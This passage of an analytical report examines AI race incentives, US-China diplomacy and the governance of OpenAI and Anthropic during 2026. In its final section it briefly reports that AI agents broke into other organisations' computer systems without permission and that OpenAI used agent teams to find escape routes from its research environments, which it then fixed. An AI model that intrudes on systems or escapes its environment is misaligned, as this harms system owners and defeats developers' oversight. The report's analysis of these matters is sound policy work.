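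This standoff requires each government to believe that its rival can detect a dangerous project, can disable it and is willing to do so. Hendrycks and colleagues think the first two are already true, because such a project would need enormous data centres that are hard to hide or defend. They think that to maintain the standoff, governments would have to make clear in advance how they would respond to each provocation, place large data centres away from cities, and allow inspections so that nobody attacks a site that only runs consumer services.

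China's willingness to attack an American AI project is harder to establish than its ability to do so. Suppose China could certainly disable the project, but with a 10% chance of starting a war as bad as being dominated. It would attack only if it saw more than a 10% chance that the project would lead to domination or disaster. If it put the chance of war at 50%, that threshold would rise to 50%. American leaders would have to guess how much risk China would tolerate from the project, and a wrong guess could start the war that the standoff is supposed to prevent.

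The comparison with nuclear deterrence is also inexact, because nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an obvious attack, whereas this form of deterrence threatens to attack a project for what it might become. Developers release stronger models every few months, and there is no obvious point at which a better product becomes a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It didn't, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

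*Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers deterrence promising, but expects it to slow AI progress rather than stop it permanently. It warns that if projects became resistant to covert sabotage, governments could deter each other only by threatening missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable.

Hendrycks and colleagues prefer deterrence to a voluntary halt in AI development, because militaries want the capabilities that a halt would forbid and neither side could check that the other had stopped. Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful about an agreement.

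### A race that defeats its own purpose

Katzke and Futerman accept the racers' assumptions for the sake of argument, namely that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that governments are rational, well informed and concerned with survival. They then argue that a country would have to get past three dangers to win the race.

The first risk is war, since a rival would see the project as a threat to its existence. Secrecy might prevent an attack, but a project of this size would be hard to hide. The leader loses its lead if a rival can steal the research, but a rival that can't steal it has more reason to attack.

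The second danger is losing control of the AI system. Only very rapid progress would put one country decisively ahead of all others, and such progress leaves little time to develop ways of controlling the system. The third is that the few people in charge of a successful project would have as much power over their own country as over foreign ones, so an American victory could end the democracy that the race was meant to protect.

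The table shows one government's payoffs in the paper's model. It follows the paper's description, which matches the printed figures only if the column player's payoff is listed first.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Government holds back | 10 | 0 |
| Government races | 2 | 1 |

Each government does best by copying the other, as in Grace's model of an AI arms race. If p is the probability that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. A government should therefore hold back if p is more than 1/9, or about 11%. This is why Katzke and Futerman think inspections don't have to be perfect.

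But this conclusion depends heavily on the payoff of 2 for racing alone. If that payoff were 9, a government would need to be at least 50% sure that its rival would hold back before doing so itself. Above 10, racing would be best whatever the rival did, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman justify a low figure by describing the three dangers, but don't estimate how likely those dangers are. Aschenbrenner would presumably choose a figure above 10 for a United States with a two-year lead, because he thinks that lead would allow time for safety. So the dispute is mostly over how well things would go for a country that won easily.

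Inspections may also be harder than Katzke and Futerman suggest. They cite research by political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who found that arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to catch cheating often expose other military secrets. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to avoid this problem because it would be separate from the rest of the economy and easy to tell apart from civilian AI. That looks doubtful in 2026, when the companies closest to superintelligence sell their best models to businesses and the public. Inspectors might have to examine the same data centres that train commercial products.

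Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) also argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. If so, governments' beliefs about each other may be the obstacle to an agreement.

### How talk of a race can start one

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that talk of an AI race is dangerous even if no race exists. It can persuade governments and companies that they have no time for precautions, make it harder for them to cooperate with supposed enemies, and start a real race. They recommended describing AI as a shared opportunity instead.

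Katzke and Futerman's payoffs show how talk of a race could lead to one. Under them, a government that sees a 20% chance that its rival will hold back should hold back too. If speeches about winning the race lower its estimate to 5%, it should race. The rival then has evidence that the speeches were true. Aschenbrenner's advice to assume an all-out Chinese effort could have this effect in Beijing, although ignoring a real Chinese effort would also be dangerous.

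The argument applies less well if governments are in a prisoner's dilemma, because they would race regardless of their rhetoric. It also doesn't show that every warning about a rival is false. Ó hÉigeartaigh has since gone further, calling the AI race "the most dangerous fiction" in the title of a chapter. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), which cites the chapter, warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war.

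Developers have a commercial reason to talk about China. The experts whom Wei's team interviewed in 2024 said companies were telling officials that regulation would make the United States lose the race. A company might say this because it is true, because it wants to avoid regulation, or both. One test of its sincerity is whether it also supports measures against China that would cost it money. Hendrycks and colleagues describe people who oppose mandatory safety tests because China might win, but also want American companies free to sell China advanced chips. Fear of China can't easily explain both positions, though some of these people say they oppose chip controls because the controls would concentrate power.

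Aschenbrenner does better on this test because he wants AI companies to adopt much stricter security and turn down money for building data centres in dictatorships, both of which would be expensive for them. But he also had a financial interest in being believed. Lawfare reported that he was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on the same thesis.

### What is known about China's aims

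Aschenbrenner writes that he does not know the Chinese Communist Party's intentions. He infers the danger from its record, including the detention of a million Uyghurs and the suppression of freedom in Hong Kong. This record is good evidence of how the party might use overwhelming power, but much weaker evidence that it is rushing to build superintelligence.

China's leader, Xi Jinping, describes his aims as cooperative. In July 2026 he told a conference in Shanghai that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country" and offered to help developing countries, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a report by China's state news agency that in November he told Trump their countries should ensure that AI stays under human control.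 These statements are weak evidence that his aims are cooperative, because a country that is behind has an obvious reason to ask the leading country to share.

China's behaviour is more informative but ambiguous. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says that Chinese buyers have ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced that the United States lets them buy, because China is developing its own. A government that expected the race to end soon would probably want every chip it could get, but one that feared a future American ban might prefer to build its own industry. Chinese developers also let anyone download many of their models, which is an odd way to seek a monopoly but could help a follower reduce the leader's advantage.

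Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that China's army wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act faster than its enemies. The evidence as a whole fits a government that wants a stronger army and less dependence on American technology. It doesn't show a rush to superintelligence, but this kind of evidence wouldn't reveal a secret project.

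### The models and the events of 2026

Trump talks as if he believes the first model. According to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, he told reporters on 20 November 2026, the day after he met Xi in Shenzhen, that "whoever wins SI wins". "SI" stands for super intelligence, his administration's name for all AI. At the Shenzhen summit he said that the United States opposed any global regulation and anything that would "control or stifle" the technology. He also told a Fox News reporter that he would accept reasonable rules, but not if they destroyed "trillions of dollars of value". That condition isn't part of any of the three models, which include national survival but not the value of companies.

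His policies fit the first model less well than his words do. His government has licensed some advanced chips for sale to China and left development to competing private companies. A government convinced that the lead would decide everything would probably do neither.

It also wouldn't leave security and safety to voluntary promises, the way the White House accord of 29 September does. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed the one-page document. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the accord's measures for each company: internal controls on dangerous capabilities, a team that checks those controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee them all. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting with Trump but didn't sign. The accord isn't legally enforceable, although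 it allows that its measures may later become law.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't create a common auditor or specify a test method. Each company can choose its own auditor, and two companies could both pass while meeting very different standards. An executive order issued the same day gave officials 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a federal definition of super intelligence. There was little public sign of results by the end of November. VOA's account of the administration's position that month doesn't mention the accord, and Frudd's describes Trump only as open to moderate rules.

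The dialogue with China is better documented. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade talks in September. On 25 September the White House announced a regular dialogue on risks and benefits, and a channel for each country to warn the other about AI incidents. The texts in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) show that the Chinese government confirmed both the next day in nearly the same words, but called the technology AI.

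By 10 November Bessent was saying that the dialogue had begun and that he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). But on 19 November officials still had to settle the details of the incident channel, Veja reports in *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*.

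At their meeting that day, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent. VOA found no mention of this in any written statement from the talks. Liao supports the principle, but warns that unless governments define which decisions humans must make, commanders under pressure may simply follow the machine's advice. In the week of the summit, the United States further restricted China's access to AI chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

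By the end of November the two governments had a forum, an unfinished warning system and an unwritten promise about the use of AI in war. None of these limits how fast either country develops AI. Bessent told an interviewer that the promise had nothing to do with competition and that the United States had to stay ahead.

Aschenbrenner's model is compatible with these modest agreements, because neither side gives up any lead by making them. Hendrycks and colleagues would welcome the incident channel, since it makes an accident less likely to be mistaken for an attack. But Hendrycks and colleagues' model depends on both governments accepting that the other could disable their AI projects, and neither has publicly accepted this. Any sabotage would probably be secret, so the public record isn't enough to rule out the model.

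Katzke and Futerman's model is difficult to test for a different reason. In their game, as in a prisoner's dilemma, a government that is nearly certain its rival will race will also race. With the payoffs in the table, the two games predict different behaviour only when a government thinks there is more than about an 11% chance that its rival will hold back, and outsiders can't observe either government's estimate. A better test would be to offer a limit on training with inspections. If both governments refused even when they thought the inspections would work, the model's payoffs would look wrong.

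### Who decides in Washington

All three models treat each country as a single player, but parts of the US government want different things. The November chip restrictions were officially a Commerce Department rule, but the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote it, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Treasury Secretary Bessent, who leads the dialogue with China, had publicly faulted Commerce the week before the summit for failing to blacklist a company. A foreign government trying to learn how much the United States fears its AI might get different answers from the Treasury and Commerce.

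The armed forces have interests of their own. Frudd reports that Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced a new command for autonomous warfare on 30 September, a day after the accord. The command doesn't necessarily conflict with the promise to involve humans in major decisions, but its officers' budgets and careers depend on more capable military AI, so they may resist a limit that the president would otherwise accept.

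Elections can discourage a president from slowing AI development, because a slowdown could hurt share prices and jobs before the next vote, while the disaster it prevented might have come years later, under another president. But some politicians already want a slowdown. In November, Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. If enough voters agreed with her, American policy could change without any change in China's behaviour, which none of the three models would predict.

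Donors could push policy in the companies' favour, but the evidence from 2026 is mixed. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, spent more than $250 million helping Trump and other Republicans in the 2024 election. According to *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, by Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations, Musk was among the executives who called for a slowdown in September 2026. Trump rejected the idea. Donations may buy access to a president, but they can't explain this decision unless the donors privately wanted something other than what they said.

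A simpler explanation is economic. Martin cites a projection that spending on AI infrastructure could reach 2.5% of US economic output in 2027, and warns that a costly decision by the leading developers would probably affect the whole economy. If a slowdown cut that spending by 40%, the direct loss of demand would equal 1% of output. American producers would lose less than that because many chips come from abroad, but a fall in share prices could add to the damage. AI shares fell in September after the executives' calls for restraint.

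This domestic loss can be added to Katzke and Futerman's game. Suppose holding back lowers the US government's payoff by 4 units, whatever China does. Holding back is now worth 10p − 4, while racing is still worth 1 + p, so the government needs to be at least 56% sure that China will hold back, up from 11%. If the domestic loss were above 8 units, the government would race even if it were certain that China would hold back. Its leaders could still say they were racing because of China, and an observer who saw only the race couldn't tell that they were wrong.

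The same reasoning weakens Katzke and Futerman's argument about the third danger. They assume that the threat superintelligence poses to a country's democracy would deter its government. It may deter citizens, but the few officials and executives who expected to control the system might see the concentration of power as a reason to build it.

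## Company charters under commercial pressure at OpenAI and Anthropic

The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic worried that whoever controlled powerful AI would rush it for profit or use it to gain power, so they gave their companies unusual legal forms meant to prevent both. A company's charter, which sets out its purpose and who governs it, can change who makes a decision and what they have to consider, but not what rivals do or what computing power costs. The histories of these two companies therefore help to show how much a developer's behaviour depends on its legal form.

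### OpenAI's nonprofit board

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit. It had no shareholders, so its board held all the formal power. Donors funded it and could stop giving, but they had no claim on future profits. Nobody stood to earn a return if OpenAI released a model early.

Donations couldn't pay for the computing power that large models needed. In 2019 OpenAI created a subsidiary that could take investors' money, and Microsoft put in $1 billion that year. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. This cap resembles the windfall clause, since it gives away part of very large profits. But it had little effect on everyday incentives, because someone who invested $10 million had the same interest in growth as any other shareholder until the stake had paid out $1 billion.

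The directors of OpenAI's nonprofit still had formal control of the subsidiary and no duty to increase investors' profits. But OpenAI had adopted the new structure because it needed money, and the company now had investors and staff whose wealth depended on its value.

In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Altman, saying he had lost its confidence. Safety concerns were apparently part of the reason, Gioino (2026) reports in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*. The directors had a clear legal right to dismiss him, but nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Microsoft and other investors also pressed for his return, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. Altman was back in five days, and two of the directors who had fired him resigned.

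OpenAI's investors and employees prevailed over the board, despite its formal power, because the company would have been nearly worthless without its staff. Microsoft's willingness to hire the employees made their threat to leave believable. Their motives are less clear. They owned valuable equity, and Altman's firing put a valuation of more than $80 billion at risk, but they may also have been loyal to him or unconvinced by the board's explanation.

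OpenAI later planned to end the nonprofit's control of the business. It dropped that plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in those states. In a recapitalisation that October, the business became a public benefit corporation and investors exchanged their capped stakes for ordinary shares. Microsoft received about 27% of the company and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, about 26%.

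The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of the company, and its safety committee can veto safety-related decisions. Investors got rid of the cap on their returns, but state officials preserved the nonprofit's formal control. OpenAI's employees had made the 2023 board back down by threatening to resign, but they had no such leverage over the state officials.

Harvard law professor Jesse Fried doubts that the Foundation will use its powers much in the near future. He told Gioino that Altman selected the current board and that nearly all of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so they would mostly be vetoing their own decisions. OpenAI removed the word "safely" from its mission statement, but Fried thinks this matters little as long as the attorneys general require the Foundation to focus on safety. He worries more that OpenAI will ask the attorneys general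 to relax the agreement if its structure makes it hard to sell shares to the public.

### Anthropic's public benefit corporation and trust

Anthropic's seven founders had all worked at OpenAI, and TIME reports that Dario Amodei wrote most of the document that committed OpenAI to safe development. The founders chose a different structure for their own company, which is a public benefit corporation. Its directors must by law weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' financial interests, and consider the interests of people affected by the company's conduct. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its October prospectus, gives the purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

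The public benefit corporation form allows directors to be cautious but gives them little reason to be. In the earlier three-month example, tests cost the developer $300 million, save it $100 million and spare outsiders $900 million. Directors of a public benefit corporation can count the $900 million and wait for the tests, or they can release the model and say that they weighed everything. Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, lets only shareholders with a large enough stake sue directors for striking the wrong balance, so the outsiders who bear the $900 million can't sue.

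The Long-Term Benefit Trust is supposed to put people on the board who will use that permission. It has seats for five trustees, who have no financial stake in Anthropic. Anthropic says existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the four trustees sitting in October 2026 as the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. None is mainly an AI safety researcher. The trust looks to Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety.

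The trust gained its power over the board in stages after 2023. The prospectus sets out how it shares control with four other groups.

| Holder | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust (one Class T share) | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | None |
| Seven founders (one Class F share) | 50.1% of general votes, including elections for the other three directors | None from this share, but about 240 million Class A shares each |
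| Public and other Class A shareholders | 49.9% of general votes | Full |
| Business partners such as Amazon and Google (Class N) | None, except where the law requires it | Full |
| Employees other than the founders (Class E) | Certain limited matters only | None from these shares |

Public shareholders cannot outvote the trust or the founders. Even if they all opposed one of the three remaining directors, the founders' single share would still elect that person. Issuing more shares doesn't weaken this control, because the founders' share always carries 50.1% of the vote.

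Each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use that share, so any four can decide, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. If no majority forms, the share's votes generally follow the split among Class A shareholders, so the public can affect the result only when the founders disagree.

The founders' control could last for decades. Libnanews' *Anthropic*, which describes the final prospectus, reports that this control ends once the number of eligible founders has stayed below three for 90 days and another 450 days have passed. The trust would keep its right to elect most of the board. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the directors would then serve staggered three-year terms, which means shareholders would take longer to replace the ones they elect.

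### When others can overrule the trust

The trust can elect a majority of directors, but it has no authority over strategy or daily management, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). It also cannot dismiss Amodei directly and would have to elect directors willing to do so. Gioino adds that some board decisions need more than a simple majority, and the trust's four directors may not be enough for those.

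The trust also has to fill its seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found that one of the trust's four board seats was vacant from May until at least early October. This left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders. Under the rules at the time, the chief executive, Amodei, could break a tie, so he would have decided any vote that split the board this way, even though the trust had the right to elect a majority.

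Before the share sale, a large enough majority of Anthropic's investors could terminate the trust and remove its directors, according to a paper by Fried and Idan Reiter that Gioino describes. loops looked for this power in Anthropic's certificate of incorporation but found only a way to convert the trust's share to ordinary stock, which required the trust's consent and a large majority of several classes of shares. The power to end the trust without its consent must therefore have been in the trust agreement, which was not public.

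On thezvi's reading, the prospectus instead lets the founders overrule the trust, but only if Anthropic's employees join them. The employees presumably have this say through their Class E shares, which carry votes on certain protections in the company's structure. Outside investors can't overrule the trust against the founders' wishes.

At OpenAI, the chief executive and staff together defeated the board, but they had to threaten to leave, whereas Anthropic's employees would be able to vote. These employees may care more about safety than outside investors do, and some joined the company for that reason. But many also own shares, and a trust that halted a profitable model would reduce their wealth. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*, one of the murkier parts of the arrangement is what would happen if the trustees lost faith in the founders.

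### The Ben & Jerry's precedent

Fried and Reiter use the term "mission guardians" for people whom a company empowers to overrule its investors for the sake of a social goal. They know of only three companies that have had them, the first of which was Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000, it agreed to have independent directors who would choose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission.

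In 2021 these directors announced that Ben & Jerry's wouldn't renew the licence of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel. Unilever objected. Several US states sold Unilever investments from their pension funds, and its shares fell by more than a fifth in six months, though the fall may have had other causes. In 2022 Unilever overruled the directors and gave the Israeli company permanent rights to sell Ben & Jerry's in Israel and the territories it controls, so the directors' decision led to the outcome they were trying to prevent. Unilever later separated its whole ice cream business from the rest of the company.

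Fried and Reiter think the same thing happened at OpenAI in 2023. The directors believed they couldn't trust Altman to run a safe company. He is still there, but the directors who cared most about safety are gone, and several leading safety researchers have left. It is hard to know what would have happened if the board had done nothing, and some of the researchers might have left anyway.

The well-known cases are mostly failures, because people appointed to protect a company's mission attract no attention when they quietly win small concessions. At Ben & Jerry's, disagreements stayed private for two decades, and the directors may have won some of them.

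Fried prefers Anthropic's trust to OpenAI's structure because investors could remove the trustees, which he thinks would make the trustees back off before a conflict became ruinous. Suppose that removing them would cost investors $5 billion in bad publicity and departing staff. The trustees could insist on a delay that cost $3 billion, because investors would lose less by accepting it, but not on one that cost $50 billion. The threat of removal therefore leaves trustees with influence only over cheap precautions, though investors' interests are most likely to conflict with everyone else's when a precaution is expensive.

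Anthropic's investors wanted this kind of limit. After Altman's firing, they asked the company's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same could happen at Anthropic, and TIME reports that he told them it couldn't. That answer would reassure an investor, but it might not reassure someone who thinks a board should be able to stop a reckless chief executive.

### Control by the founders

Anthropic defends founder control as a way to protect safety from the stock market. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* quotes the prospectus as calling the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". If the chief executive of an ordinary listed company spent $300 million on a delay, angry shareholders could vote to replace the board, or a hostile buyer could take over the company and cancel the delay. At Anthropic, neither could succeed without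 the founders' agreement, and Anthropic warns buyers in the prospectus that it may make decisions that hurt its financial performance. Investors bought the shares anyway, so the founders didn't have to give up control to raise money.

Founder control is a good answer to the complaint that shareholders will always force a listed company to hurry, but it also protects a company from shareholders who want more safety. The Straits Times points out that Meta, which Mark Zuckerberg controls through a special class of shares, for years resisted shareholder activists concerned about children's safety. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims over the issue.

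Critics of Anthropic's structure say it replaces one unaccountable interest with another. The Los Angeles Times calls the founders' control "impregnable" and compares the company's stated purpose to Google's old motto, "Don't be evil", which didn't prevent Google from violating users' privacy. If four founders came to care more about winning than safety, public shareholders could not remove them. The trust could still elect directors who disagreed with the founders, but it would need the employees' support to survive the conflict.

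The founders also have a financial stake. At the offer price of $83, each founder's roughly 240 million shares were worth about $20 billion. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity, which would leave about $4 billion. If a delay lowered the share price by 10%, a founder would personally lose about $400 million, which may not matter much to someone so rich. But the founder's planned donations would also shrink by $1.6 billion. Someone who expects those donations to save lives could find that a stronger reason to hurry than personal wealth.

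Beliefs can have a similar effect. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reports that Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, has drawn attention to Anthropic's remark that "you can't do safety from second place". Founders who believe this will try to stay ahead whether or not shareholders ask them to. In the race game, they would behave like a team with high enmity because they think a rival's victory would be dangerous, and a charter that gives them control does not change that belief.

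### What Anthropic raised and what it owes

Anthropic sold about 980 million shares in November 2026, raising $81.3 billion, of which it was due to receive about $79.4 billion. It also raised $26 billion privately from companies including Nvidia, Microsoft and Google's parent, Alphabet, according to The Tech Portal. Together with the $131.8 billion it had at the end of September, these proceeds would give it about $237 billion.

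Anthropic has about $895.4 billion of purchase and lease commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. In the third quarter of 2026, it had revenue of $16.96 billion and an operating loss of $567 million. At that rate, the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue, and the $69.8 billion due within 12 months is slightly more than one year's revenue.

These commitments weaken Anthropic's incentive to slow down because doing so would save it little on computing. They don't by themselves make releasing a model more profitable, since Anthropic must pay whether it releases one or not. But a company that rents computing power by the month can save money by slowing down and renting less, whereas the Los Angeles Times reports that Anthropic can't cancel several of its largest contracts. If Anthropic stopped training and selling new models for three months, it would lose revenue and still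 owe about $17 billion for that period on average. It could use the chips for safety research or for serving existing models, so the money wouldn't necessarily be wasted.

A short delay wouldn't threaten Anthropic's survival, since its cash would cover more than three years of payments at next year's level. A long delay might, because the payments are likely to rise. If the remaining $826 billion came due evenly over the following nine years, Anthropic would owe about $92 billion a year. Giving the founders voting control wouldn't remove that obligation. To meet it, the company needs revenue to keep growing quickly or investors to keep lending, and both probably depend on better models.

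Amazon and Google can influence Anthropic without votes. Each owns a stake worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, mostly non-voting. But Anthropic has committed to pay Amazon $110 billion and Google $114.5 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times, and thezvi expects it to need still more computing power. A supplier that disliked a long pause could offer worse terms on the next contract. There is no public evidence that either company has done so, and Google's stake could also make it less hostile to the success of Anthropic, its rival.

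### Three statements about slowing down

Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, used to include a promise to pause development if the company's safety measures weren't adequate, whatever its rivals did. The company removed this promise in February 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*. thezvi found a refusal to slow down alone in the October prospectus, which is consistent with the revised policy. thezvi also reports that the prospectus describes a business plan of using AI to build better AI, and claims that the company will lose to rivals if this fails.

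On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei described the company's position very differently. In a statement quoted by Hindustan Times, he said Anthropic would "not bend to either business or political pressure" and would pace both the training and the deployment of its systems for as long as it took to be confident they were safe.

Suppose a model fails its safety checks while a rival is only a month behind. Under its policy before February, Anthropic would have stopped. According to the prospectus, it wouldn't slow down alone. Amodei's statement implies that it would stop again, because his promise didn't depend on what rivals do.

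As worded, the last two statements are inconsistent. Amodei promised to take as long as necessary over training as well as release, and a company that does this for each new model will slow its overall progress whenever safety work falls behind. The statements could be reconciled if they mean that Anthropic might hold back a particular model it considers unsafe, but will not slow its overall progress unless others do too. The prospectus allows for holding back a model, since it warns that the company's public purpose may lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* The prospectus is probably the better guide to the company's commitments, because investors can sue over misleading claims in it.

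In a statement titled "MisAnthropic", published the day before trading began, the Center for AI Safety said that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" and accused it of using its reputation to win trust while retreating from its commitments. The signatories included the Nobel prize-winning economist Oliver Hart and Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of the rival developer xAI. The center also alleged that Anthropic had tried to weaken AI bills in California and New York while publicly supporting stronger oversight.

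Amodei had answered similar charges from Calvin in October by listing costly things the company had done, including delaying its Mythos model, refusing to sell to Chinese companies and clashing with the US military over its use of Anthropic's models. Mowshowitz agrees that these steps were costly, but thinks that other considerations forced Anthropic to take several of them. The list also included a gift of about 5% of the company to a public benefit fund. Those shares were worth about $70 billion at the offer price, and the gift is hard to explain if the founders wanted only to maximise shareholders' profits.

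Giving away shares doesn't slow development, however, so it is weak evidence of what Anthropic would do if safety required it to fall behind. The six-week training delay that Amodei announced soon after the listing is more relevant. The company chose to wait even though its computing and other commitments for six weeks come to about $8 billion at next year's average rate. But a company with a lead of a few months could wait six weeks and still be ahead. A harder test of his promise would be safety work that took six months while a rival released a better model.

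## How the models fare against the 2026 calls for a slowdown

Anthropic's six-week delay was one of several pauses by AI developers in the second half of 2026. Each incentive model implies something about when a developer would pause and for how long, so these pauses are a rough test of them.

### July to December 2026

Security incidents over the summer, in which AI agents got into other organisations' computer systems without permission, prompted many of the steps described here.

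On 28 July, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, including chief executives and chief scientists, published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, says the tools are for use if a slowdown ever becomes necessary. The signatories thought that "intense competitive pressure" kept any company from slowing down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording.

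In August OpenAI announced it had paused part of its training for two weeks. Business Standard reports that it also delayed parts of the development and release of its Astra model. On 31 August Anthropic said it had paused its higher-risk training for several weeks.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both companies, resigned from Anthropic before his stock options vested. On 8 September he wrote that the two were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", as Kim recounts in *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way*.

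Four days later Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He proposed that developers host outside evaluators with the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that their governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the evaluators at once. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that day's replies. Musk, who had stayed out of earlier industry calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right" within an hour. Altman agreed and promised evaluators too. Demis Hassabis, the chairman of Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but said the details needed work. On 15 September Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety concerns, according to ETV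 Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models again on 20 September, and later that month it shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI used teams of AI agents to look for ways out of its research environments, fixed the weaknesses they found and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company announced this on 23 October.

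On 30 November Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had also moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, from November to January. It had transferred dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was transferring more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company would not use that model to make the next generation more capable.

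### What developers did without their rivals

| Developer | Did or promised alone | Wanted all developers to do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Paused risky training, delayed its next model, brought in evaluators, began 14-day waits | Accept common limits on pace and a legal wait of 60 to 90 days |
| OpenAI | Paused training twice, shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, promised evaluators | Commit never to build superintelligence that people can't control |
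| Google DeepMind | No known pause | Submit models to a standards body that could coordinate a slowdown |
| xAI | No known pause | Let rivals review models before release |
| Meta | Delayed Muse | No known proposal |

The steps that companies took alone were temporary or left them in charge of the details. According to thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, even the evaluators have less access than Amodei promised, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property.

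By early December no group of developers had announced a joint limit on pace. The White House accord contains no speed limit. OpenAI called for a shared commitment on superintelligence on the same day that Amodei published his second essay, but it named no threshold, timeline or enforcer. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Amodei's proposed legal speed limit also had no bill text, sponsor or committee.

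Competition law was an obstacle to a joint limit. The US Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts treat a bare agreement between competitors to produce less as illegal whatever its purpose. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could see a pact to slow AI development this way, in which case a safety justification probably wouldn't save it. Companies would face less legal risk if they funded safety research together while each set its own timetable, but such an arrangement wouldn't commit anyone to slowing down. Lawmakers, regulators and smaller companies resisted the antitrust waiver that Amodei wanted, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. In November, lawyers including Seul, Kully and Serafino (2026) were still publishing advice on reducing the risk, in their case in *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit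 Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts*.

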